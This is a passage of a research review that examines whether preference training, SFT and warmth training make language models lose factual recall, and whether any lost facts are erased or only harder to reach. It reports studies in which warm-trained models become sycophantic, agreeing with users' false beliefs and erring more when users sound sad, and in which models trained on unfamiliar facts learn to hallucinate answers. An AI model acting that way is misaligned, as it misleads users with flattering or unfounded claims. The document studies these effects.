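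Small losses also seem typical of general preference data. Kim and colleagues divided a preference dataset into four groups by how much harm they expected the pairs to do. They repeated this for three measures of risk and trained on each of the 12 resulting groups separately. The average loss of general ability ranged from 0.08 to 1.77 points, so the choice of pairs made a large relative difference, but even the largest loss was modest.

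### Scores below the level of guessing

Some relatives of DPO have done much worse. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, first trained Llama 3 8B on eight sets of questions about common sense and school science. They then trained it on ordinary instructions, and finally on preference pairs. After the first stage, the model answered 85.0% of the questions correctly on average. The scores after the last stage depended heavily on the method:

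| Method in the last stage | Average accuracy | Accuracy on yes/no questions (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|
| None (after first stage only) | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| DPO | 83.8 | 73.0 |
| DPO with LoRA | 85.0 | 74.4 |
| KTO | 76.2 | 44.5 |
| SimPO | 70.5 | 33.6 |
| R-DPO | 70.4 | 25.3 |

KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs. SimPO uses no reference model, and R-DPO adds a penalty for length. Ordinary DPO lowered the score by only 1.2 points, and the instruction training in between may have caused some of that drop. With LoRA, the score didn't drop, but the model also improved less at following instructions.

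With the other methods, a score of 25% on the yes/no questions can't come from missing knowledge alone, because a model that had forgotten everything and guessed would get about half of them right. Many of the replies must have been neither a clear yes nor a clear no. Yang and colleagues looked at some of the responses and found that models had started responding to the content of the options instead of choosing one. Some replied "Sorry, I don't know." The researchers attributed this to the models forgetting the task format and understanding the questions less well.

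The refusals are harder to interpret than the format errors. Preference training may have taught the model to refuse questions it could answer, or the model may have become less certain of the answers.

The eight question sets are also an odd measure of what a model knows, because the researchers had just taught it to answer them. Their second experiment is closer to a test of knowledge from pretraining. They trained Llama on mathematics, using SFT and then DPO, and tested it on school science questions that weren't in the training. The score fell from 58.9 to 57.2 after DPO. This drop could be chance, because Maiya and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.4 points on a similar test.

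### Evidence that DPO helps

In one comparison, preference training made responses more factual. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) applied SFT to LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, then trained copies of the result with DPO, KTO and other methods on about 20,000 examples, roughly half of them about safety. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded the responses, passing those it judged at least as factual as a reference answer.

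DPO and KTO did best on test prompts that differed from the training data. On a set of general requests, 60.5% of the SFT model's responses passed, compared with 66.2% after DPO and 66.9% after KTO. On a set of harder instructions, the figures were 75.8%, 85.0% and 85.8%. These results come from a setting that makes the models' word choices fairly random. With less randomness, DPO's lead over SFT shrank to 1.4 points on the first set and 7 on the second.

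This test has an advantage over MMLU because the models had to write their own answers, but it measures something broader than recall. The judge was instructed to rate an answer as less factual if it failed to answer the question correctly or contained errors, and the researchers define factuality to include completeness. The DPO model wrote longer responses than the SFT model, and a longer response can look more complete without being evidence of more knowledge. Many of the prompts also don't call for a specific fact, such as one about how long it would take to paint a room.

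The judge is also fairly noisy. It agreed with human annotators on factuality 77.6% of the time, compared with the 62.5% expected if the judge and the annotators had each passed three quarters of the responses at random.

The advantage on unfamiliar prompts may be specific to LLaMA-7B. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2, the SFT model did 13 and 32 points better on the two unfamiliar sets than on the familiar one. The DPO model did 7 points worse on the first and 4 points better on the second.

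The comparison, the gains on TruthfulQA in FocalPO, and the results for the calmer Gemma, which kept its scores on every benchmark its developers tried, all count against the idea that DPO generally makes models less factual. But none of these results comes from a test like TriviaQA, and a model can become more careful about misconceptions while forgetting some obscure facts, such as dates.

### Open-ended recall after ordinary SFT

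The clearest drops in recall come from SFT unrelated to character. Chen and colleagues had their medically trained models answer questions from memory on TriviaQA and on PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure people, places and works. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted one fell from 65.0% to 44.0% on TriviaQA and from 19.3% to 11.6% on PopQA. Its MMLU scores rose by less than a point.

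The benign personas' steady MMLU scores are therefore no proof that their recall was intact.

Exact matching exaggerates the damage. On a looser measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, Llama fell by 14 points on TriviaQA, compared with 21 on exact matching. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell from 30.6% to 1.0% on exact matches but still scored 13.6 on the looser measure. It also did slightly better on MMLU, so it is very unlikely to have forgotten almost every answer. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the failures they sampled to the form of the answer, but some of the answers were wrong.

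*InstructReplay* (2026) describes the opposite change of style, in which three chat models became terse after fine-tuning on 9,600 short factual answers. These answers were about 30 tokens long, compared with about 340 for the models' usual responses. After the training, scores fell by 35 points on average on four tests where the models had to write a response, while MMLU scores stayed within 3 points. On one set of reasoning tasks, the share of responses in which the scoring script couldn't find an answer rose from 6% to 45%.

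Character training deliberately changes style, so it could easily cause losses of this sort. These losses would matter less to users, who can often find the right answer in a reply that a scoring script marks wrong.

Yuan separated format errors from wrong labels in the labelling task that suffered most from DPO. Replies in the wrong format became common for a while and then became less common, but wrong labels in the right format kept increasing, on average, as the margin grew. The task involved choosing labels for queries rather than recalling facts, but the result shows that better scoring wouldn't always eliminate a decline.

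SFT can also damage recall directly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes training models on a mixture of facts they already know well and facts they don't know, then testing them on other facts they knew well before training. Training on the unknown facts made the models worse at recalling these other facts. A character dataset could have this effect by accident, because responses written by a large teacher model may contain many facts that a small student has never learned.

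### How directly each case bears on recall

The ratings below depend on whether the model had to produce facts itself. The last column gives the most likely explanation, which most of the experiments didn't test.

| Case | Training | Change in score | Bearing on recall | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues, misaligned Llama | Character | MMLU 67.4 → 53.9 | Weak | Trained to answer wrongly |
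| Maiya and colleagues, benign Qwen | Character | TruthfulQA 54.7 → about 47.5 | Weak | Shift in answer probabilities |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral 7B | General DPO | MMLU 59.7 → 57.4 | Weak | Unclear, possibly lost facts |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | SimPO, a relative of DPO | Common sense 85.0 → 70.5 | Weak | Lost answer format |
| Janiak and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | General DPO | Factuality 60.5 → 66.2 | Moderate | Better or fuller answers |
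| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Medical SFT | TriviaQA 65.0 → 44.0 | Strong, but no character | Mostly answer format, some wrong answers |

Mistral's 2.3-point loss on MMLU is the best candidate for a case where preference training itself removed factual knowledge. A chattier style shouldn't affect the usual MMLU scoring much, and nobody was trying to teach the model wrong answers. But the result comes from one model, trained with a very low beta.

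## Does warmth make models less accurate, or does any fine-tuning?

Two research teams trained models to be warmer and then asked them factual questions. Both found more wrong answers after the training, but the first team blames warmth, while the second blames training on conversations that don't resemble the tests. The warmth of the training data probably does reduce accuracy to some extent, particularly when a user sounds sad, but neither team's control cleanly separates that effect from the effect of the underlying conversations.

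### Five models trained to be warm

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They sampled equally from six kinds of exchange, including factual questions, creative writing and advice, and ended up with 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 responses. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every response to sound like a close and supportive friend, instructing it to keep the facts unchanged. To check the rewrites, they compared 50 of them with the originals.

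They used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on these rewrites. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, an older model, to calculate how much more likely each response was to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply for two epochs and then levelled off, so they tested the models after the second epoch.

The test had 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, plus 125 about conspiracy theories and other false claims. The models answered in their own words. GPT-4o graded the answers and had to accept any that contained the right information, so a warm model didn't lose marks for pleasantries. Its grades matched one human rater's on 90% of a sample and another's on 86%.

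After training, the models' error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the false claims and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Warm responses were slightly shorter than the originals, but adjusting for length only lowered the average increase to 6.99 points.

The researchers also added remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, for instance by mentioning bad news that day, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. Sycophancy explains only about 3.4 points of that gap, because in the same analysis the warm models' error rate was 7.6 points higher even when the user gave no opinion.

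### How large is the effect?

The paper's abstract puts the increase in errors at "+10 to +30 percentage points", which is larger than any of these averages except those for sadness and false beliefs. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes results for each model. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with the first three columns averaged over the four tests:

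| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User is sad and states a false belief | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 | −13.0 | −15.1 | −8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.8 | −11.5 | −10.2 | −0.1 |
| Mistral-Small | −15.1 | −9.2 | −13.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −9.7 | −20.8 | −27.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −2.3 | −6.9 | −2.1 |

On plain questions, only Mistral-Small lost more than 10 points. Across all combinations of model and added remark, about a third of the losses reached 10 points, and the largest was 27.5. So the range in the abstract describes the worse cases, not the average loss.

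The effect of sadness also varied. It made the loss much larger in both Llama models and in Qwen, but smaller in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The average of 11.9 points combines these opposite effects.

The 7.43-point figure is based on over 30,000 graded answers, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain it. But five models are a small sample of those a developer might use. Treating them as a sample gives an average loss of 6.8 points on plain questions, with a standard error of about 2.6. Another model might lose much more, or nothing.

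### Why MMLU mostly missed it

Mistral-Small's MMLU score didn't change, although its free-text accuracy fell by 15 points. Lucky guesses on MMLU's four-option questions can't explain the difference. They would shrink a loss of 4.9 points only to about 3.7, and MMLU has enough questions to detect a change of that size.

The multiple-choice format is a more likely reason. A model that only picks a letter has less room to comfort the user or treat a rumour as an open question than one answering in free text. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small called it an "intriguing piece of history" and wrote that many believe he escaped. The MMLU questions also contained no sad remarks or false opinions, and the researchers made the models' word choices less random than in the other tests. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth training changes the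 balance between accuracy and other aims in open-ended answers, rather than lowering ability in general.

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the opposite result, losing 8.6 points on MMLU and almost nothing on plain questions in free text. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, also trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on warm rewrites of ShareGPT conversations, and found modest MMLU losses in all of them. They avoided multiple-choice questions in their safety tests because warmth training makes models worse at keeping to the answer format. Some of the small Llama's MMLU loss may therefore come from formatting errors, and its score is a poor guide to what it would get wrong in conversation.

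### The cold control

To test whether warmth or fine-tuning in general caused the warm models' extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with "cold" responses, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. After this training, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the added remark. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them.

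The responses to sadness are the strongest evidence in the paper that tone matters. A sad remark lowered the warm Qwen's accuracy from 73.0% to 60.8%, but the cold Qwen's only from 81.4% to 80.9%. The two models had trained on the same user messages with the same settings. The remark contained no information about the question, so a general loss of knowledge wouldn't explain why it hurt the warm model so much more.

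The results for Llama 70B are harder to interpret because cold training raised its accuracy on plain questions from 78.3% to 85.4%. Terse versions of ChatGPT's answers can't have taught it that much medicine and trivia, so the direct style itself must have helped, perhaps because the model gave a definite answer more often. The warm Llama scored about 12 points below the cold one, but about 7 of those points come from the cold model's improvement, so the cold model isn't a neutral baseline.

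The researchers trained the cold version of GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm version, cutting the multiplier from 0.25 to 0.1 because cold training was unstable at the higher rate. The lower rate alone could have left the cold model closer to the original.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold responses may differ in more than warmth, and write that warmth-related changes "probably" caused the losses in accuracy. The University of Oxford's announcement of the study, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, omits that caution and lists "Warmth itself is the cause" among its key findings.

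### The same kind of conversations with their tone left alone

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on ChatGPT's original responses, which the cold control doesn't show. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at a larger size (15,870 conversations) in three versions. The neutral version kept ChatGPT's responses unchanged. The warm version used rewrites based on Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. The adaptive version matched the tone to the request, with direct answers to factual questions, firm corrections of mistakes and warmth for emotional problems.

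They trained three models of 8 billion parameters on each version. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which the first team had also used. The others were Qwen3 8B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model built on it. These are the changes in accuracy after neutral and warm training, in percentage points:

| Model | TriviaQA, neutral | TriviaQA, warm | TruthfulQA, neutral | TruthfulQA, warm | MedQA, neutral | MedQA, warm |
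|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2 | −6 | −9 | −9 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −14 | −5 | −3 | −2 | −10 | −9 |

Averaged over all nine results, the neutral models lost 6.3 points and the warm ones 5.9, so comparing a warm model with its original can't show how much of the loss is due to warmth. The warm training did work as intended, since the warm models scored 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than the neutral ones on a test that rated the empathy of responses to mental health questions from 1 to 5.

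Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is distribution shift, not warmth. ShareGPT consists of long, multi-turn conversations, while the tests use single questions. This is plausible, but several features of the experiment make it less damaging to the first team's findings than it seems.

The TruthfulQA and MedQA questions were multiple-choice here, a format that mostly did not reveal the effect of warmth in the first study. Only the TriviaQA questions required the models to produce facts themselves. On those, warmth lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen by 4 points more than neutral training did, while DeepSeek scored 9 points higher with warmth. Answers had to match an accepted answer, so a wordier style could also have lowered the warm models' scores.

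The instructions during testing may have hidden some of the warmth too. The untrained Llama's scores on ten of the 11 tests match those it got under a system prompt with instructions to be concise and avoid emotional language. The trained models probably had the same prompt. If so, they were under instructions not to sound warm while the effects of their warmth were being measured.

Shi and colleagues also trained their models much more heavily than Ibrahim and colleagues did, with nearly five times as many passes over conversations and twice the learning rate, so their neutral training may have caused larger losses than the original dataset would have. The only model both teams tested was Llama 3.1 8B, the one in which Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no loss on plain questions. No one has trained a neutral version of Mistral-Small or Qwen 32B, the two models that lost most.

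DeepSeek's large losses after neutral training may have a separate cause. Its developers trained it to reason at length before answering, and ChatGPT's responses from 2023 or earlier contain no such reasoning. The neutral training may have disrupted DeepSeek's reasoning, which would hurt any answer that depended on it. Its score on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell from 82% to 55%.

### What 500 questions can show

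Shi and colleagues give no error bars, but we can estimate them. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error (the typical size of the error that comes from the choice of questions) is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Llama answered 66% of 500 TriviaQA questions correctly before training, and the standard error of that score is √(0.66 × 0.34/500), or about 2.1 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √2 × 2.1, or about 3.0 points, because both scores have sampling error. A difference would then have to be around 6 points to be unlikely to arise by chance.

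By that standard, Llama's 2-point loss after neutral training could easily be chance, and its 6-point loss after warm training is borderline. The 4-point difference between the two versions, which is the point in dispute, is only 1.3 standard errors. The same is true of Qwen. DeepSeek's 9-point difference, at nearly 3 standard errors, is the only clear one, and it favours the warm version.

This calculation is too pessimistic because the models answered the same questions. Many questions are so easy that both models get them right, or so obscure that both get them wrong. Those questions add noise to a comparison of overall scores without helping to show which model is better. A paired comparison uses only the questions on which the models disagree. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach for comparing language models. For right-or-wrong answers, *Resolution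 Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which checks whether the disagreements favour one model by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the neutral and warm Llamas disagree on 60 of the 500 questions, with the neutral one right on 40 and the warm one on 20. The standard error is about √60/500, or 1.5 points, so the 4-point difference is unlikely to be chance. If they instead disagree on 160 questions, split 90 to 70, the difference is still 4 points but the standard error is about 2.5, so chance remains a reasonable explanation. The published scores fit both cases, but anyone with the individual answers could check which is true without training another model.

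Ibrahim and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is one reason their comparisons are statistically stronger. But their main regression has a weakness: it treats different models' answers to the same question as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids a similar problem by resampling whole questions, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The average effect of warmth is about 16 times its reported standard error, so it would still be statistically significant after a correction of that size.

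Some of the noise comes from the models rather than the questions, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In one case described in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging each model's results over five successive training checkpoints raised a paired difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples. Comparing two finished models doesn't show how much their answers would change if the models were trained again, so both studies would be more convincing with several training runs per condition.

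### Training data that resemble the tests

If a mismatch between training data and tests causes the losses, better-matched data should prevent them. Shi and colleagues built a dataset of 4,803 examples from sources similar to their tests, including mathematics problems, medical questions and requests for emotional support. GPT-4o wrote two sets of responses, one warm throughout and one with the tone adapted to the subject. They call training on this data task-aligned training.

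On TriviaQA, which supplied none of the training questions, the losses nearly disappeared:

| Model | Before training | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 66 | 67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54 | 51 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 49 | 49 | 45 |

The warm models also stayed within 2 points of their original scores on TruthfulQA and MedQA. Apparently, a developer can train a model on warm responses without noticeably reducing its recall, at least on this scale.

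However, these models gained little or no empathy on the same 5-point scale. Llama gained 0.14 points and DeepSeek 0.09, compared with 0.81 and 0.94 after warm training on ShareGPT, while Qwen's score fell by 0.39. Shi and colleagues point out that this test covers only mental health questions, and that the warm version scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons on their six other measures of empathy. Even so, these models may have lost less accuracy partly because they gained less warmth.

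It could also reflect less training. The dataset had less than a third as many examples as the ShareGPT one, and the examples were mostly shorter exchanges written by a newer model. Any of these differences could have reduced the damage. A neutral version of the task-aligned data would have helped separate their effects from the effect of tone, but the researchers didn't make one.

The warm and adaptive versions allow a fairly direct comparison of tone, because GPT-4o wrote both in reply to the same prompts. Neither consistently led to better recall. But on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm models scored 15, 29 and 7 points lower than the adaptive ones. With 125 questions, the first two differences are too large to be chance. The adaptive data included firm corrections of users' mistakes, which may have taught honesty directly, so the differences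 can't be attributed to warmth alone. Still, they fit the first team's view that warmth affects what a model will tell people more than what it can recall.

Shi and colleagues put emotional remarks before or after factual questions and found that the task-aligned warm models were about as sensitive to them as the untrained ones. On TriviaQA, the warm Llama lost 5 points and the untrained one 4, while the warm DeepSeek lost 1 and the untrained one 4. This differs from the first team's result for sadness, but Shi and colleagues' models were much less warm.

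They also used reinforcement learning to reward empathy in Qwen 2.5 7B. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29%. The model wrote its own responses during this training, so ChatGPT's old answers can't explain the drop. But the training conversations were all emotional, which is another mismatch with trivia questions, and the result comes from a single run.

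### Cold rewrites and untouched responses

Cold training did little harm and neutral training did a lot. These results seem to contradict each other, but the two sets of responses differ in more than tone. GPT-4o wrote the cold responses by removing the warmth from its own warm rewrites, while the neutral responses came straight from an older version of ChatGPT. Rewrites by a stronger model may be clearer, better organised or closer to how current models write, and that alone may make training on them less harmful.

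Shi and colleagues' results give some support to this idea. Neutral training lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 14 points, while warm training raised it by 2. Warmth itself is unlikely to improve arithmetic, so the rewriting may have improved the data in other ways. If it did, comparison with the neutral control underestimates the harm from warmth, because the warm responses were rewritten and the neutral ones weren't. The cold responses have the same author as the warm ones, but their terse style can raise accuracy, so comparison with the cold control may overestimate the harm.

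The neutral responses may also be less neutral than they sound because of how the conversations were sampled. Both teams reserved a sixth of their data for refusals, which they identified by phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize". ChatGPT also uses those phrases when it apologises after a user corrects it. In Shi and colleagues' version, equal sampling roughly doubled this category's share, from 8% to 17%. The neutral data may therefore contain many examples of ChatGPT backing down, and the instructions for cold rewriting could have removed some of them.

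Ibrahim and colleagues found that training on warm rewrites leads to more errors than training on cold rewrites of the same conversations, and that in some models the difference is much larger when the user is sad. Shi and colleagues found that ordinary ShareGPT training can lower small models' scores as much as warm training does. These findings are compatible. The 7.43-point increase in the first study may not come entirely from warmth, but the second study doesn't establish that warmth is harmless or that distribution shift explains the harm from neutral training.

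### An experiment that would decide it

The missing comparison is between warm rewrites and rewrites that keep the original tone. GPT-4o would paraphrase each ShareGPT response in a warm style, in a cold style and with no change of tone, keeping the lengths similar. Researchers would train Mistral-Small and Qwen 32B on each of these versions and on the untouched responses, using identical settings and repeating each run several times. They would then ask the models TriviaQA questions in free text, with and without a sad remark, and the grader would accept a correct answer in any wording.

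If warmth causes the errors, the warm models should do worse than models trained on same-tone paraphrases. If training on the conversations causes them, models trained on any of the rewritten versions should lose about the same amount of accuracy. A difference between models trained on the same-tone paraphrases and those trained on the untouched responses would measure the effect of having GPT-4o write the responses.

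The test would need more questions than either team used. If two versions disagree on 12% of the questions, the test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy. TriviaQA has far more than that, so the main expense would be the training runs.

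## Are the facts erased or only harder to reach?

If a model dates the Suez Canal correctly before character training and wrongly afterwards, training may have overwritten the date (overwriting), or the new style may have made the date harder to produce (lost access). Training may also have taught the model to answer whether or not it has learned the fact, so that it guesses when it could have recalled the date (guessing).

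More than one of the three explanations can be true at once. The evidence suggests that sudden, large drops in accuracy happen mostly because the model can no longer reach facts it still stores, and that training on unfamiliar facts also does slower damage that is harder to reverse. Overwriting can't fully explain the losses after warmth training, because some of them appeared only when the user sounded sad. But the experiments that best separate the explanations used training on facts, general chats or artificial tasks, so applying their results to a character trait such as warmth involves some inference.

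### How much models forget in practice

If post-training routinely overwrote facts, models should fail many questions afterward that they could answer before. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) tested nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 public benchmarks. Each pair was one model before and after a stage of training.

They counted the individual questions that went from right to wrong, because an average can hide losses. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, the model may have lost 14% of the questions and gained 4%. Some of the lost ones were only lucky guesses in the first place. The researchers estimate that share as

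losses from guessing = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

where a and b are the accuracies before and after training, and k is the number of options. In this example it is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves a loss of about 12%.

Harmon and colleagues found that turning base models into chat assistants caused low to moderate losses, where low means below 10% of the questions and moderate means between 10% and 20%. The losses were worst in culture and general knowledge, and larger models lost less. Most of the earlier studies they list had found severe forgetting, typically after fine-tuning a model on one task after another (continual learning). In one exception, SFT and DPO in sequence caused a loss of about 2% on MMLU.

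Broad training data probably explains part of the difference. Models trained on a mix of subjects tended to forget less, while some models trained only to reason about code forgot a lot. Developers also tend to release the versions that do well in their tests. Character datasets are often narrow, so a small team that trains on one may see forgetting closer to that in the continual-learning experiments.

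Some of the remaining losses aren't overwriting either. A coding model might answer a question about the US president and then continue writing code, which makes its answer hard to extract. Another model replied with a number when it should have given an option's letter. The correction for guessing also doesn't account for facts that a model answers correctly only some of the time. If a model gets a question right half the time, it has a 25% chance of answering correctly on the first test and incorrectly on the second, which looks like forgetting even if nothing has changed.

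### Forgetting follows the change in output

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that how far a model's weights move is a poor predictor of how much it forgets. The simplest account of overwriting implies that forgetting should increase with that distance. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, SFT had lowered the model's scores more across six general benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA.

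To look for the cause, they used a small image network that could recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They retrained it on digits alone and accepted any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so that the network could solve the task in many ways. How much it forgot about clothing depended almost entirely on one quantity:

average of KL(π₀, π) over prompts from the new task

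Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one. The divergence takes them in the opposite order from DPO's objective, so it is large when the trained model rarely gives answers that the starting model often gave. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

Reinforcement learning keeps this divergence small because it strengthens answers that the model already gives fairly often. Shenfeld and colleagues call this tendency RL's Razor. When they ran SFT on the correct labels closest to the starting network's own predictions, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. SimPO, a relative of DPO, behaved like ordinary SFT when both the right and the wrong answers came from outside sources, so learning from rejected answers didn't by itself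 prevent forgetting. The researchers didn't test DPO on pairs that the model had written.

For character training, this suggests that off-model responses put old abilities at more risk than on-model ones. It doesn't show what happens to those abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues don't explain why the divergence matters, and a benchmark marks an answer wrong whether the model has lost the fact or only failed to produce it.

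### Facts that come back

A more direct test is to try to recover the facts. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

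The researchers then retrained copies of the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. A copy taken after those 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and one taken at the end of training scored 96%. The retraining didn't include the answers to the test questions, so those facts must have survived. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had kept its knowledge but lost the ability to apply it to the task.

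In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen. They also used invented people, and drew their hometowns, employers and other details from two separate lists. After pretraining a model on people from both lists, they fine-tuned it on new people whose details all came from one list. Recall of facts from the other list collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined.

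The collapse comes from what the new examples have in common. Each of them pushes the model towards the same list of answers. The model handles all questions about hometowns in much the same way, so the push also moves its internal state for the old questions, and answers from the wrong list win. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shift starts to get in their way, and further training reverses it. The researchers split the effect into two parts:

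change in an old fact's scores = change shared by all old facts + change specific to that fact

When they subtracted the shared part, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained.

The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, an existing pretrained model, and tracked facts that it had answered correctly. When they trained it on facts about invented people, its accuracy on the old facts collapsed, recovered and then gradually declined, as before. When they trained it on which companies make which real products, accuracy on the old facts never recovered on its own, probably because a product's type hints at its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training doesn't reverse it. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

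A model can therefore answer wrongly throughout its training while most of the facts are still in its weights. The slow erosion is more likely to be a case of overwriting. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, with 1 billion parameters, and the examples in their new data shared answers rather than a tone. But responses in a character dataset also have a lot in common, so they could plausibly cause a shared shift.

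### An unfamiliar style of reasoning

A new style can also hide an ability by disrupting the steps that lead to an answer. The group that tried to teach Qwen pirate speech with DPO found evidence of this in a 2026 study of SFT on off-model data. They used LoRA to train various student models on a teacher model's answers to everyday requests, then gave them four tests of 200 problems each. Most students kept their scores on MMLU and instruction following, but some did much worse on competition mathematics, particularly the harder problems.

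Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so imitating a weaker teacher doesn't fully explain the decline. In one experiment, the training data included the teacher's answers under one prompt label and the student's usual kind of answer under another. The students then reasoned badly under the teacher's label but as well as before under their own, which doesn't fit general damage to the weights.

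The researchers think that the training forced student models into a style of reasoning that they use badly. For instance, after training on a Llama model's answers, Qwen models stopped laying out mathematical work in their usual notation. The strongest evidence is that further training on a small number of ordinary chat answers, which the student had written before the experiment, usually restored most of its performance. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen models still recovered, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama remained somewhat impaired.

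This study is about reasoning more than recall. A hard mathematics problem takes hundreds of tokens of working, so an unfamiliar style has many more chances to cause an error than it does in recalling a date, which takes only a few tokens. The steady MMLU scores don't show that recall is intact, because Chen and colleagues' medically trained Llama also kept its MMLU score while its free-text recall fell sharply. It is therefore still unknown whether off-model SFT makes facts harder to produce, and whether a little on-model data would bring them back.

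### Right answers in the rejected response

DPO can also make a known fact harder to produce when the rejected response in a pair contains the right answer in an unwanted style. Training then lowers the probability of the answer along with the style. This differs from likelihood displacement, where the chosen response loses probability.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, studied this question in a model that had learned new information from documents. Their preference pairs used a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two thirds of the pairs, the two answers agreed on the facts and differed only in style, such as length and wording. Standard DPO didn't improve accuracy. Accuracy rose when the researchers reversed the preference in the pairs that differed only in style, so that the pressure on style cancelled out.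 Both versions used the same reference answers, which suggests that the gain came from better access to facts the model already had.

Yamamoto and Kawahara also argue that DPO leaves stored knowledge largely alone, because its ideal solution can't move far from the reference model:

KL(π*, π₀) ≤ (gain in average reward)/β

This limit can be too loose to guarantee that any particular answer survives training. With beta at 0.1 and a gain of 0.5, the divergence can reach 5. If a model gives the right answer to a question 99% of the time before training and never gives it afterwards, the divergence for that question can be as low as log 100, or about 4.6, which is within the limit.

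### Learning to answer without knowing

The guessing explanation began as a conjecture that a model may learn to state things without any basis if its training responses contain facts it doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

To find out which facts the model could already recall, the researchers asked it each question under ten different prompts, each with four solved examples. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and as highly known if the most likely answer was right under all ten prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

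The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and the harm came only as it learned them. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned. If half of the set is unknown, the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by about 4 points as the model goes from learning none of the unknown facts to all of them. The measured fall from the best stopping point was 4.2 points. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% once the model had learned the whole set.

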